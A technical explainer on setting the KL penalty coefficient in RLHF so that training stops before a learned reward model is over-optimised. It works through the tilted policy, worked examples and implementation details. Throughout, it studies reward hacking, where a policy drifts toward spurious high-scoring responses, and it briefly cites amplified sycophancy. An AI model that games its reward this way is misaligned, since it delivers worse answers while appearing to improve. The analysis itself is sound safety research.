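# Choosing the KL coefficient so that training stops before a reward model misleads

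## Reward models, the KL penalty and its coefficient

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score any response, and reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. A language model trained this way for long enough produces responses that score well but that people dislike, so most RLHF implementations subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model. The KL coefficient, β, multiplies this penalty. A large β keeps the model close to where it started and gives up some of the possible improvement, while a small β may let it move past the turning point, after which a higher score no longer means a better response. Training past the turning point is called over-optimisation.

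### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three usual phases of RLHF. First, a pretrained language model learns to imitate good responses (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare the fine-tuned model's responses, and a reward model is trained on these comparisons. The third phase is reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT models used about 13,000 prompts in the first phase, 33,000 in the second and 31,000 in the third. Labellers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt.

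Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people for comparisons because, when they tried numerical ratings early on, people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that little was lost by using comparisons instead of ratings.

To turn comparisons into a score, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

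P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The right-hand side depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the choices that people made as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log P(the choice the person made), which is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

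Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Teams choose the zero point by convention. For instance, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries in its data averaged 0.

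In the third phase, the language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and it starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. In each cycle, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the responses that scored better than expected more probable. Nobody reads the responses during this loop, and the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's third phase had no human labels.

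### Proxy, true and gold reward

The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is how good a response is by the standard people care about. Nobody can compute it, so researchers can only sample it by asking people to judge responses.

The reward model's scores can differ from human preferences for several reasons. Stiennon and colleagues cite the model's limited capacity and the small amount of comparison data, which came from a rather narrow range of summaries. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves about 60% of the time on four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%.

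Noise of this kind partly averages out over many labels, but systematic errors do not, and those are the errors a policy can learn to use. Stiennon and colleagues found a bias toward longer summaries by asking labellers to make small edits that improved a summary, then checking whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their larger model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. For edits that improved a summary by shortening it, the model's rate was only 62.6%, against 76.4% for people, so a policy trained on this score gets some reward for padding.

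Sometimes the labels are flawed. The summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the text, and labellers liked the results. One explanation the researchers offer is that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model trained on such labels could reproduce them perfectly and still not measure what the researchers wanted.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They wanted to track true reward during optimisation, but that would have taken far more human labels than they could afford. In place of human labellers, they used a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, called the gold reward model, and treated its score as the truth. The gold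 model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure the gold score at any point.

Much of the quantitative evidence on over-optimisation comes from experiments in which a gold reward model stands in for people and labels the data used to train proxy reward models. The gold model is itself learned and makes errors, and the proxies may share some of its blind spots because they share its architecture. It also labels every pair consistently, which people don't. A turning point in gold reward shows where a proxy diverges from the gold model, but it is an extrapolation to assume that a proxy would diverge from human judgement at the same KL distance.

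### KL divergence and the penalised objective

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that entered the third phase. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

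Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | log(policy / reference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.588 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.609 |

The policy gives A nine times in ten, so the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio, is 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.37 nats. The log-ratio for a single response can be negative, as it is for B, but the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

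Swapping the roles of the two models gives 0.51 nats instead. This asymmetry is one reason the KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners call it one, as Lambert points out in *Regularization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. Putting the policy first is practical because the average runs over responses that the policy is generating anyway, so it can be estimated by computing the probability of each response under both models and subtracting the logarithms. This order also makes the KL divergence larger when the policy favors responses that the reference model rarely gives. If the policy always gives a response that the reference model gives once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the reference model gives it once in a million times, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats.

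Training then maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

averaged over prompts. In the usual implementation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, describes, the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues token by token.

Suppose A has a proxy reward of 1 and B has a proxy reward of 0. The move in the table raises the expected proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, and adds 0.37 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.18, which is less than the gain, so the move improves the objective. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, and the policy would score higher by staying where it was. β is therefore the amount of proxy reward that a move must gain per nat to offset the penalty.

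With β = 0, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near the reference model, and the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward. A real run with β = 0 starts at the reference model and moves in small steps, so its length still limits how far the policy goes. With a very large β, the penalty for any sizeable move exceeds the reward it gains, so the policy stays practically identical to the reference model and the human comparisons used to train the reward model have almost no effect. Between these extremes, the exact optimum is the tilted policy, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(proxy reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

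### Why staying close should help

The usual argument for the penalty starts from the reward model's training data, which consists of human comparisons between responses written by the fine-tuned model or something like it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from supervised models. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons, each pairing an output of one supervised model with either a human-written summary or another output of that model. A reward model therefore scores text like its training data when the policy is near the reference model, but has to extrapolate when the policy is far from it. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a main reason for the constraint, and Ziegler and colleagues had already described the penalty as keeping the policy within the range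 where the reward is valid.

The drift is easy to see in the length of responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) cites an earlier analysis in which responses kept getting longer after RLHF, and it proposes retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses so that its training data keeps up. Ziegler and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. They trained one policy while collecting new comparisons of its outputs, and another using only comparisons of the original model's outputs. Their results suggest that the drift matters more for some tasks than others. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy with new comparisons 71% of the time. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, the new comparisons made no visible difference.

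The argument also has a gap, because KL divergence measures distance from the reference model, and the reward model's accuracy need not change with that distance. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence, and that other changes increase KL divergence without affecting either reward.

The penalty guards against reward errors and also keeps responses varied. In the story-continuation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only the style, so it was the penalty that kept the text coherent and on topic. A team with an excellent reward model would therefore still have reasons to keep β above zero.

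The KL penalty was still the most common restraint in RLHF as of 2026, according to Lambert. Many recipes have dropped it where a program checks the response instead of a learned reward model, as in much training on mathematics and code. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent models trained without the penalty. He attributes the change to checkable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation. The choice of β matters most where the score comes from a learned model.

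### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling optimises against a reward model without any training. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Raising n applies more optimisation, much as lowering β does. Researchers often use best-of-n as a low-compute test of what a reward model rewards.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is log n − (n−1)/n. If u is the fraction of the reference model's responses with a lower proxy reward than a given response, then u has density 1 under the reference model and n·u^(n−1) under best-of-n. The log-ratio of these densities is log n + (n−1) log u, and log u averages −1/n over best-of-n responses, which gives the formula. The divergence is 1.2 nats at n = 8, 3.2 at n = 64 and about 5.9 at n = 1,000. It grows so slowly that Gao and colleagues needed n = 60,000 to reach 10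 nats.

The derivation assumes that no single response has noticeable probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a prompt has two equally likely responses. Even if the policy always returns the better one, it is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference model, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The paper also shows that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely response. For n = 1,000, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response is likelier than about one in 20 million. Free text of a paragraph or more may well meet that condition, but a one-word answer won't, so KL figures for best-of-n on short answers are suspect.

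### Setting β without seeing the true reward

Someone choosing β can track the proxy reward and the estimated KL divergence at every step of the run. Both tend to rise when the run is going well, but both can also keep rising after the turning point, while labellers would say that the responses were getting worse. Stiennon and colleagues found this when they asked labellers.

Asking labellers is slow and expensive. The training comparisons for that project took thousands of labeller hours, and one reinforcement-learning run on its larger model, of 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days. Trying ten values of β would therefore take about 3,200 GPU-days, before anyone judged the summaries. A gold reward model doesn't solve the problem for a real product either, because a team that had a better reward model would normally train against it. A team can therefore measure the true reward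 only late and on small samples, if at all, but it must choose β, or a rule for adjusting it, before the run starts.

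## How lowering the coefficient moves the model towards spurious responses

The tilted policy is the exact optimum of the penalised objective, and its formula shows which responses gain probability as β falls. These include spurious responses, which have a high proxy reward but a low true reward. Spurious responses can be so rare in the reference model that nobody has ever seen one, yet still dominate the tilted policy once β is low enough. True reward may rise before that happens, and the same formula gives a criterion for where the rise ends.

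### Deriving the tilted policy

Take a single prompt. Write ref(y) for the reference model's probability of response y, r(y) for its proxy reward, and π(y) for the probability that the policy gives it. The problem is to choose values of π(y) that sum to one and maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ref(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

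r(y) − β (log(π(y) / ref(y)) + 1) + μ = 0

Since β and μ are the same for every response, log π(y) equals log ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating and normalising gives the tilted policy:

π(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The objective is concave in π, so this is its only maximum. (Z has to be finite, which can fail if proxy rewards have heavy tails.)

Z cancels when two responses are compared. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on image generators, write the ratio as

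π(A) / π(B) = ref(A) / ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If response A is rarer than response B in the reference model but has a higher proxy reward, A becomes more likely than B when β falls below the gap in proxy reward divided by log(ref(B)/ref(A)). This threshold does not depend on the true reward of either response.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward model, and the tilted policy is the posterior. In their appendix, they make this literal by treating exp(r(y)/β) as the probability that a response counts as optimal. They assume that no proxy reward is above zero, so that this probability never exceeds one. If the rewards are bounded, subtracting a large enough constant always achieves this. The tilted policy is then the distribution of the reference model's responses,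 given that they are optimal.

On this reading, β sets how strongly the reward model's scores count as evidence. Halving β squares the likelihood ratio between any two responses, as if a second, independent reward model had returned exactly the same scores. Lowering β from 1 to 0.2 counts the scores five times, but they all come from one reward model, so its mistakes are counted five times too.

As β approaches zero, the probability collapses onto the top-scoring response because the evidence outweighs any nonzero prior. Responses that tie for the top score share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. A response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero, but a language model gives almost any text some probability.

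Korbak and colleagues distinguish a badly specified target from a failure to approximate a good one. When the tilted policy is full of spurious responses, the target is badly specified, because the posterior follows correctly from wrong evidence. They also concede that their view so far offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters such as β.

### An example with three kinds of response

Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of response to a prompt, and the proxy is right about all but one response in a thousand.

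| Kind | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Spurious | 0.001 | 4 | −2 |

At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of an ordinary response by 1, a good one by e² = 7.39 and a spurious one by e⁴ = 54.6. The products are 0.9, 0.732 and 0.055, which sum to Z = 1.686. Dividing by Z gives 53.4% ordinary, 43.4% good and 3.2% spurious responses. The same steps give the other rows of the next table. The KL divergence is the expected proxy reward divided by β, minus log Z.

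| β | Ordinary | Good | Spurious | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.70 | 30.7% | 58.9% | 10.4% | 1.59 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 2.45 | 0.52 | 2.67 |
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 3.99 | −1.98 | 6.86 |

Lowering β to 1 mostly replaces ordinary responses with good ones and roughly quadruples the true reward. Between β = 0.70 and β = 0.5, the share of good responses hardly changes, while the share of spurious responses triples as they replace ordinary ones. By β = 0.2, nearly all responses are spurious, and the KL divergence is close to its ceiling of log 1,000 = 6.91 nats, the divergence of a model that gives only spurious responses.

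Spurious responses become as common as good ones when β falls to 2/log 99, or 0.435. Making them a million times rarer in the reference model would only lower this threshold to 0.109, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of their rarity, while β divides the reward directly. A reference model that almost never produces bad responses therefore gives less protection than its sample quality suggests.

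The proxy reward and the KL divergence rise in every row, and they have to. It is easiest to see this in terms of 1/β, the strength of the tilt. (Several of the papers cited here write β for what is 1/β in this notation, so their β grows as the penalty weakens.) *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence of a tilted policy changes with 1/β at a rate of

(1/β) × the variance of proxy reward under that policy

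and the expected proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the variance itself. Neither rate can be negative, and neither involves true reward. Along this family of policies, then, watching the proxy reward and the KL divergence can't reveal the turning point.

At the optimum, one more nat of KL divergence raises the proxy reward by β. No policy has a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that tilted distributions trace the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, which many training methods aim for.

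### Where true reward peaks

Write t(y) for the true reward of a response. Its expected value under the tilted policy is

(Σ ref(y) t(y) exp(r(y)/β)) / Z

Differentiating the sum on top with respect to 1/β brings down a factor of r(y), and differentiating Z does the same. The quotient rule then gives

rate of change of true reward = E[r t] − E[r] E[t]

where the averages are over the tilted policy's responses. The right-hand side is the covariance of proxy and true reward under the current policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded measure of behaviour, and use it to study how often a model agrees with a user's false belief.

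As 1/β increases, the probability of each response changes at a relative rate equal to its proxy reward minus the policy's current average, so responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Average true reward rises as long as this shifts probability towards better responses, which happens when the covariance between proxy and true reward under the current policy is positive.

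In the example, E[r t] at β = 1 is 0.434 × 4 − 0.032 × 8 = 1.48, and E[r] E[t] is 0.997 × 0.803 = 0.80, so the covariance is 0.68. Because the covariance is positive, lowering β slightly still raises true reward. At β = 0.5 the covariance is −1.52, so lowering β further reduces it. The covariance is zero at β = 0.704, where true reward peaks at 0.971 and the KL divergence is 1.18 nats.

Only 10% of responses are spurious at the peak. The share of good responses keeps growing past the peak, until the average proxy reward reaches 2 at β = 0.59. Someone who saw this growth could easily conclude that training should continue.

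Dividing the rate for true reward by the rate for KL divergence gives the change in true reward per nat, which is β × covariance / variance of proxy reward. At β = 1, an extra nat raises proxy reward by 1 and true reward by 0.54. At β = 0.5, it raises proxy reward by 0.5 but lowers true reward by 0.52.

At a peak, the covariance changes from positive to negative as β falls. A covariance near zero doesn't by itself indicate a peak. At β = 0.2, for example, it is only −0.04 because almost all the responses are of one kind and so vary little.

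Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same zero-covariance condition for a softened version of best-of-n, which picks one of n samples at random with weights that grow exponentially with their scores. They prove that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

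This is too strong as stated, because true reward can change direction more than once as β falls. If the example had a fourth kind of response, with a reference probability of one in 100 million, a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of 3, true reward would still peak at about 0.97 near β = 0.70 and fall to about zero at β = 0.4, but it would then climb to 3.0 at β = 0.2. True reward can turn only once as β falls if, as a function of proxy reward, it changes direction at most once. This holds in the three-response example, where it goes from 0 to 2 to −2. Nobody can check this condition for a real reward model, so there is no guarantee that true reward is at its highest at the zero-covariance point, only that it stops improving there. It would still be reckless to keep lowering β through a decline in the hope that true reward recovers.

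With many prompts, the rate of change is the average of the within-prompt covariances. One value of β can therefore be past the turning point for some prompts and short of it for others. Differences in average reward between prompts don't affect the rate, because the tilt only moves probability among responses to the same prompt. A covariance computed over a pooled set of prompts can be positive only because both rewards are higher on easier prompts.

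### Three meanings of "the proxy has decoupled"

People use "the proxy has decoupled from true reward" and "the policy has hacked the proxy" to describe any of three different events. In the example, these events happen at very different values of β.

| Event | β | KL (nats) | Spurious share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy reward pulls ahead of true reward | any finite value | above 0 | above 0.1% |
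| True reward peaks | 0.704 | 1.18 | 10% |
| True reward falls below the reference model's | 0.456 | 3.25 | 42% |

The gap between proxy and true reward is six times the spurious share here, so it widens as soon as the model starts to tilt away from the reference model. At β = 1 the gap is 0.19, up from 0.006 in the reference model, but true reward can still rise as β falls further, so a team that stopped as soon as it saw a gap would give up real improvement. Measuring the gap also takes care, because the zero point of a proxy reward is a convention and human judgements may be on a different scale.

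The peak is what matters for choosing β, and Khalaf and colleagues call it the hacking threshold. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a later threshold, at which optimising a proxy has left true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. They reason, sensibly, that a merely mediocre policy has not obviously hacked anything and that the starting policy is a natural baseline. He and colleagues adopt the same threshold.

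But this baseline is too lenient for setting β. At β = 0.5, the example's policy has a true reward of 0.52, which is above the reference model's 0.196, so by this definition it has not hacked the reward. Yet its true reward has fallen by almost half from its peak, and a third of its responses are spurious. Two papers could report the onset of hacking at 1.2 and 3.2 nats for the same run because they define hacking differently.

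### Why correlation on the reference model's responses does not locate the peak

Before training, a team can check the proxy by sampling responses from the reference model, having people judge them, and measuring how well the proxy agrees with those judgments. In the example, the exact correlation between proxy and true reward on those responses is 0.95. Most teams would be satisfied with that, but the policy still passes its turning point after little more than one nat of KL divergence.

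The correlation carries some information. The covariance under the reference model, 0.35, gives the initial rate at which true reward improves, and Shapira and colleagues show that this first-order estimate is accurate when the tilt is weak. Extrapolating it linearly predicts a true reward of 0.89 at β = 0.5 and 1.94 at β = 0.2, but the actual values are 0.52 and −1.98.

An ordinary correlation goes wrong because it weights every response equally. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the total change in true reward from the reference model exactly equals the covariance, on the reference model's own responses, of true reward with exp(r/β), divided by Z. At β = 0.7, this formula weights a good response 17 times as heavily as an ordinary one, and a spurious response 303 times as heavily. In principle, the reference model's responses determine the whole curve, but the location of the peak depends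 on responses that a modest sample may not contain. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no spurious responses, in which case the measured correlation in this example is exactly 1.

True reward can keep rising as β falls even when the correlation is low. Suppose the rarest responses in the example had a proxy reward of 40 and a true reward of 3. The correlation would drop to 0.56 because their proxy reward is too high. But the proxy would still rank all three kinds of response correctly, so the covariance would stay positive and true reward would keep rising at every β. The turning point depends on whether the responses gaining probability are worse than those they replace, which a single correlation does not measure.

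*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related case in which another common check, the proxy's mean squared error, fails. A model gives a bad output with small probability ε. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1 and good ones have 0, but the proxy mistakenly gives bad outputs a reward of γ. The proxy's mean squared error on the model's own outputs is ε(1+γ)². If ε is 0.001 and γ is 1, this is 0.004, which is small only because bad outputs are rare. Yet the tilted policy gives bad outputs half the time at β = 0.145, and almost always as β goes to zero. True reward falls from the start as β is lowered, without first reaching a peak.

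The paper then analyses how many expert labels are needed to repair the proxy when there are K distinct bad outputs and each label corrects only its own output. If the labelled outputs are sampled from the reference model, the number required grows roughly in proportion to K/ε. Favouring outputs that optimisation could make common removes the factor of 1/ε. Real labels usually generalise to similar responses, so sampling from the reference model should require fewer extra labels in practice, but it can still miss the relevant responses.

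Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with true reward on the base policy's behaviour. They prove that a penalty for leaving that behaviour guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. Their guarantee suggests measuring distance with χ² divergence, which increases far more than KL divergence when a rare response becomes common. The guarantee gives only a lower bound on true reward, so it can't be used to find where true reward peaks. In their experiments, which include RLHF, the correlation seen on the base policy broke down when they optimised the proxy without such a penalty.

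### A real run need not reach the tilted policy

The discussion so far concerns exact optima. Computing the tilted policy would require summing over every possible response to get Z, which is infeasible for a language model. Training instead adjusts a network's parameters using sampled responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the exact posterior, and Shapira and colleagues describe PPO as approximating the tilted policy only near convergence and with a sufficiently expressive model.

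An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) puts a price on missing the target. Any policy's shortfall from the best possible value of the penalised objective equals

β × KL(policy ‖ tilted policy)

At β = 0.7, a policy that never gives a spurious response but otherwise keeps the tilted proportions falls only 0.08 short of the optimum, out of a possible 0.75. Its true reward is 1.31, compared with 0.97 for the tilted policy. At β = 0.2, its true reward would be almost 2.0, compared with −1.98 for the tilted policy, but it would fall 1.08 short of the optimum, out of a possible 2.62. The objective therefore favours giving spurious responses only slightly at the higher β, but strongly at the lower one.

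Which of them a run ends up near depends on what it samples. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy generates, and at the start of training only one in a thousand is spurious. A short run might never sample one, so it could do better than the formula predicts. A long run that samples a few will reinforce them, and the policy may generalize their shared features to other prompts. The tilted policy shows which way the objective pushes the model at each β, but how far the model moves depends on the run's path and length.

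There is some evidence that trained models behave like members of one tilted family. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that the reference model and any one tilted policy determine all the others. Raising each ratio π(y)/ref(y) to the power k, multiplying by ref(y) and normalising gives the tilted policy for β/k. They applied a token-by-token approximation of this rule to trained models and found that the results behaved very similarly to models retrained at the new β, though they did not expect an exact match. This supports using the family to compare values of β, but it does not establish that the models had converged to the tilted policy, so a real run may pass the peak at a different β from the one an exact calculation gives.

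## What a value of the coefficient means in a training run

A recipe that lists only β = 0.05 omits most of what determines how far the policy will move. The same value can penalize divergence strongly in one codebase and not at all in another, depending on the scale of the reward, whether the code sums or averages the KL divergence over a response's tokens, and how it turns the penalty into a gradient.

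### Reward scale

In the tilted policy, the proxy reward appears only as r(y)/β. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β.

In the example with three kinds of response, true reward peaks at 0.97 when β is 0.704. Suppose another team uses the same β with a reward model that ranks responses in the same order but gives scores twice as large. Its tilted policy gives spurious responses 74% of the time and has a true reward of −0.98. If the scores were half as large as the original ones, the policy would stop well short of the peak, at a true reward of 0.59.

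Reward models can easily differ this much in scale, because the Bradley–Terry model ties the size of a score gap to how consistently people choose the better response. Two groups of labellers can agree about which responses are better, but if one group makes more careless mistakes, the reward model trained on its labels learns smaller gaps. The same β then keeps a policy trained with that reward model closer to the reference model.

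### Normalising the reward

Many implementations rescale rewards to keep the size of updates steady. One method, whitening, subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. Its effect on the KL coefficient, β, depends on whether it happens before or after the penalty is subtracted. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO implementations that subtract the penalty from the raw score and then normalise the result. This divides reward and penalty by the same number, so the balance between them doesn't change.

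If the code whitens the scores first and subtracts the penalty afterwards, σ becomes part of the coefficient:

r/σ − β × KL = (r − βσ × KL) / σ

In units of the raw reward, the coefficient is now βσ. With σ = 2, a β of 0.05 acts like 0.10, and this effective value changes during the run if σ does.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gives each prompt its own effective KL coefficient. It samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues point out that the KL penalty, which is a separate term, is not normalised. On the scale of the original scores, the effective coefficient is therefore β times the group's standard deviation. At β = 0.04, it is 0.08 for a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.004 for one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

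GRPO's scaling of rewards is a concern with a learned reward model, because small differences in score are often noise, and GRPO enlarges them until they count as much as large differences on other prompts. The KL penalty doesn't grow with them, so the effective coefficient on those prompts is lower. As training makes the responses to a prompt more alike, their scores tend to become more alike too, which lowers the effective coefficient further.

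If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, which it reaches when 8 of 16 responses are correct. It is 0.24 when only one is correct. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the reward term is zero and only the penalty has an effect. Dr. GRPO, a variant used in several of the experiments below, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so β stays in units of the raw reward.

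### Nats per token and nats per response

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log-ratio for the response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Lambert's sample code computes the KL divergence by this sum. Many training logs show the average per token instead, which makes the divergence look small. For 200-token responses, 0.05 nats per token is 10 nats per response, about the same divergence as best-of-n sampling with n = 60,000.

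Averaging can also change the penalty itself. If the code subtracts β times the per-token average from the score of a 200-token response, each nat of response-level KL divergence lowers the score by β/200. Matching a recipe that uses the sum would take a β 200 times larger. But in GRPO as usually written, the average over tokens applies to both the reward term and the KL term, so it doesn't change their relative weight. A log from such a run can show a per-token KL divergence even though β still weights the sum against the reward.

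Response length changes the effect of β even when two recipes share a convention. At 0.05 nats per token, a 2,000-token response is 100 nats from the reference model, and at β = 0.05 the summed penalty is 5. That is enough to cancel a reward advantage for which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the higher-reward response is preferred 99% of the time. A team that reuses a β from short summaries for long reasoning should therefore expect the model to move much less per token from the reference model.

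In the charts of Liu and colleagues, the KL loss stays at around 0.001 or below, on responses of 1,000 to 1,300 tokens. What that value means depends heavily on its unit. If 0.001 is an average per token, the policy is about one nat from the reference model, but if it is a total per response, the policy has barely moved.

### Sample estimates of the KL divergence

Computing the exact KL divergence would require summing over every possible response. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* notes that even for a single token, computing it over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so implementations estimate it from the tokens the policy samples.

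 For a sampled token or response, let δ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Three estimators are common:

- k1 = −log δ
- k2 = ½ (log δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

k1 is the plain log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence, and it varies a lot between samples. k3 adds δ − 1, which averages zero over the policy's samples, so k3 has the same average as k1 but is never negative. k2 is also never negative, but it is biased. The two-response prompt from the first section, where the reference model gives each response half the time, shows all three:

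| Response | Policy probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.1 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average over the policy's responses | | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

Practitioners often prefer k3 because it has lower variance. Liu and colleagues object that this advantage holds only while the two models are close. The table supports their objection, since the standard deviation of k3 here is 0.67, slightly more than the 0.66 of k1.

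k3 can also mislead someone who is watching a run. Suppose the policy now gives A 99.9% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.69 nats, but k3 is only 0.19 for A and is very large for B. A batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing no B, in which case the k3 estimate is 0.19. The estimator is still unbiased, because rare batches with enormous values make up the difference, but the usual reading is less than a third of the true figure. k1 would read 0.69 on the same batch.

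AlpacaFarm, an RLHF codebase, replaces negative values of k1 with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) explains that this lowers the variance of the estimate but biases it. In the table, this would raise the average from 0.37 to 0.53.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A KL estimator that is correct on average can still push the policy in the wrong direction, because training follows the gradient of the penalty, and that gradient depends on whether the code adds the estimate to the reward or to the loss.

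If the penalty is in the reward, the code treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts it from the score. Responses with a large penalty then become less likely, just as responses with a low score do. If the penalty is in the loss, the code differentiates the estimator itself with respect to the model's parameters. The true gradient of the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of

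log(π(y) / ref(y)) × the gradient of log π(y)

Putting k1 in the reward gives exactly this. If k1 is in the loss instead, its gradient is just the gradient of log π(y), because the reference model's probability doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. That gradient averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so the penalty only adds noise, whatever the value of β. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with k1 in the loss and β = 0.5, the training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run without a penalty.

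k3 in the reward fails differently. In the table, the policy gives B too rarely, so a penalty should make B more likely. k1 does this, since subtracting −1.609 is a bonus. k3 charges B 2.391 and A only 0.143, which pushes the policy further from the reference model.

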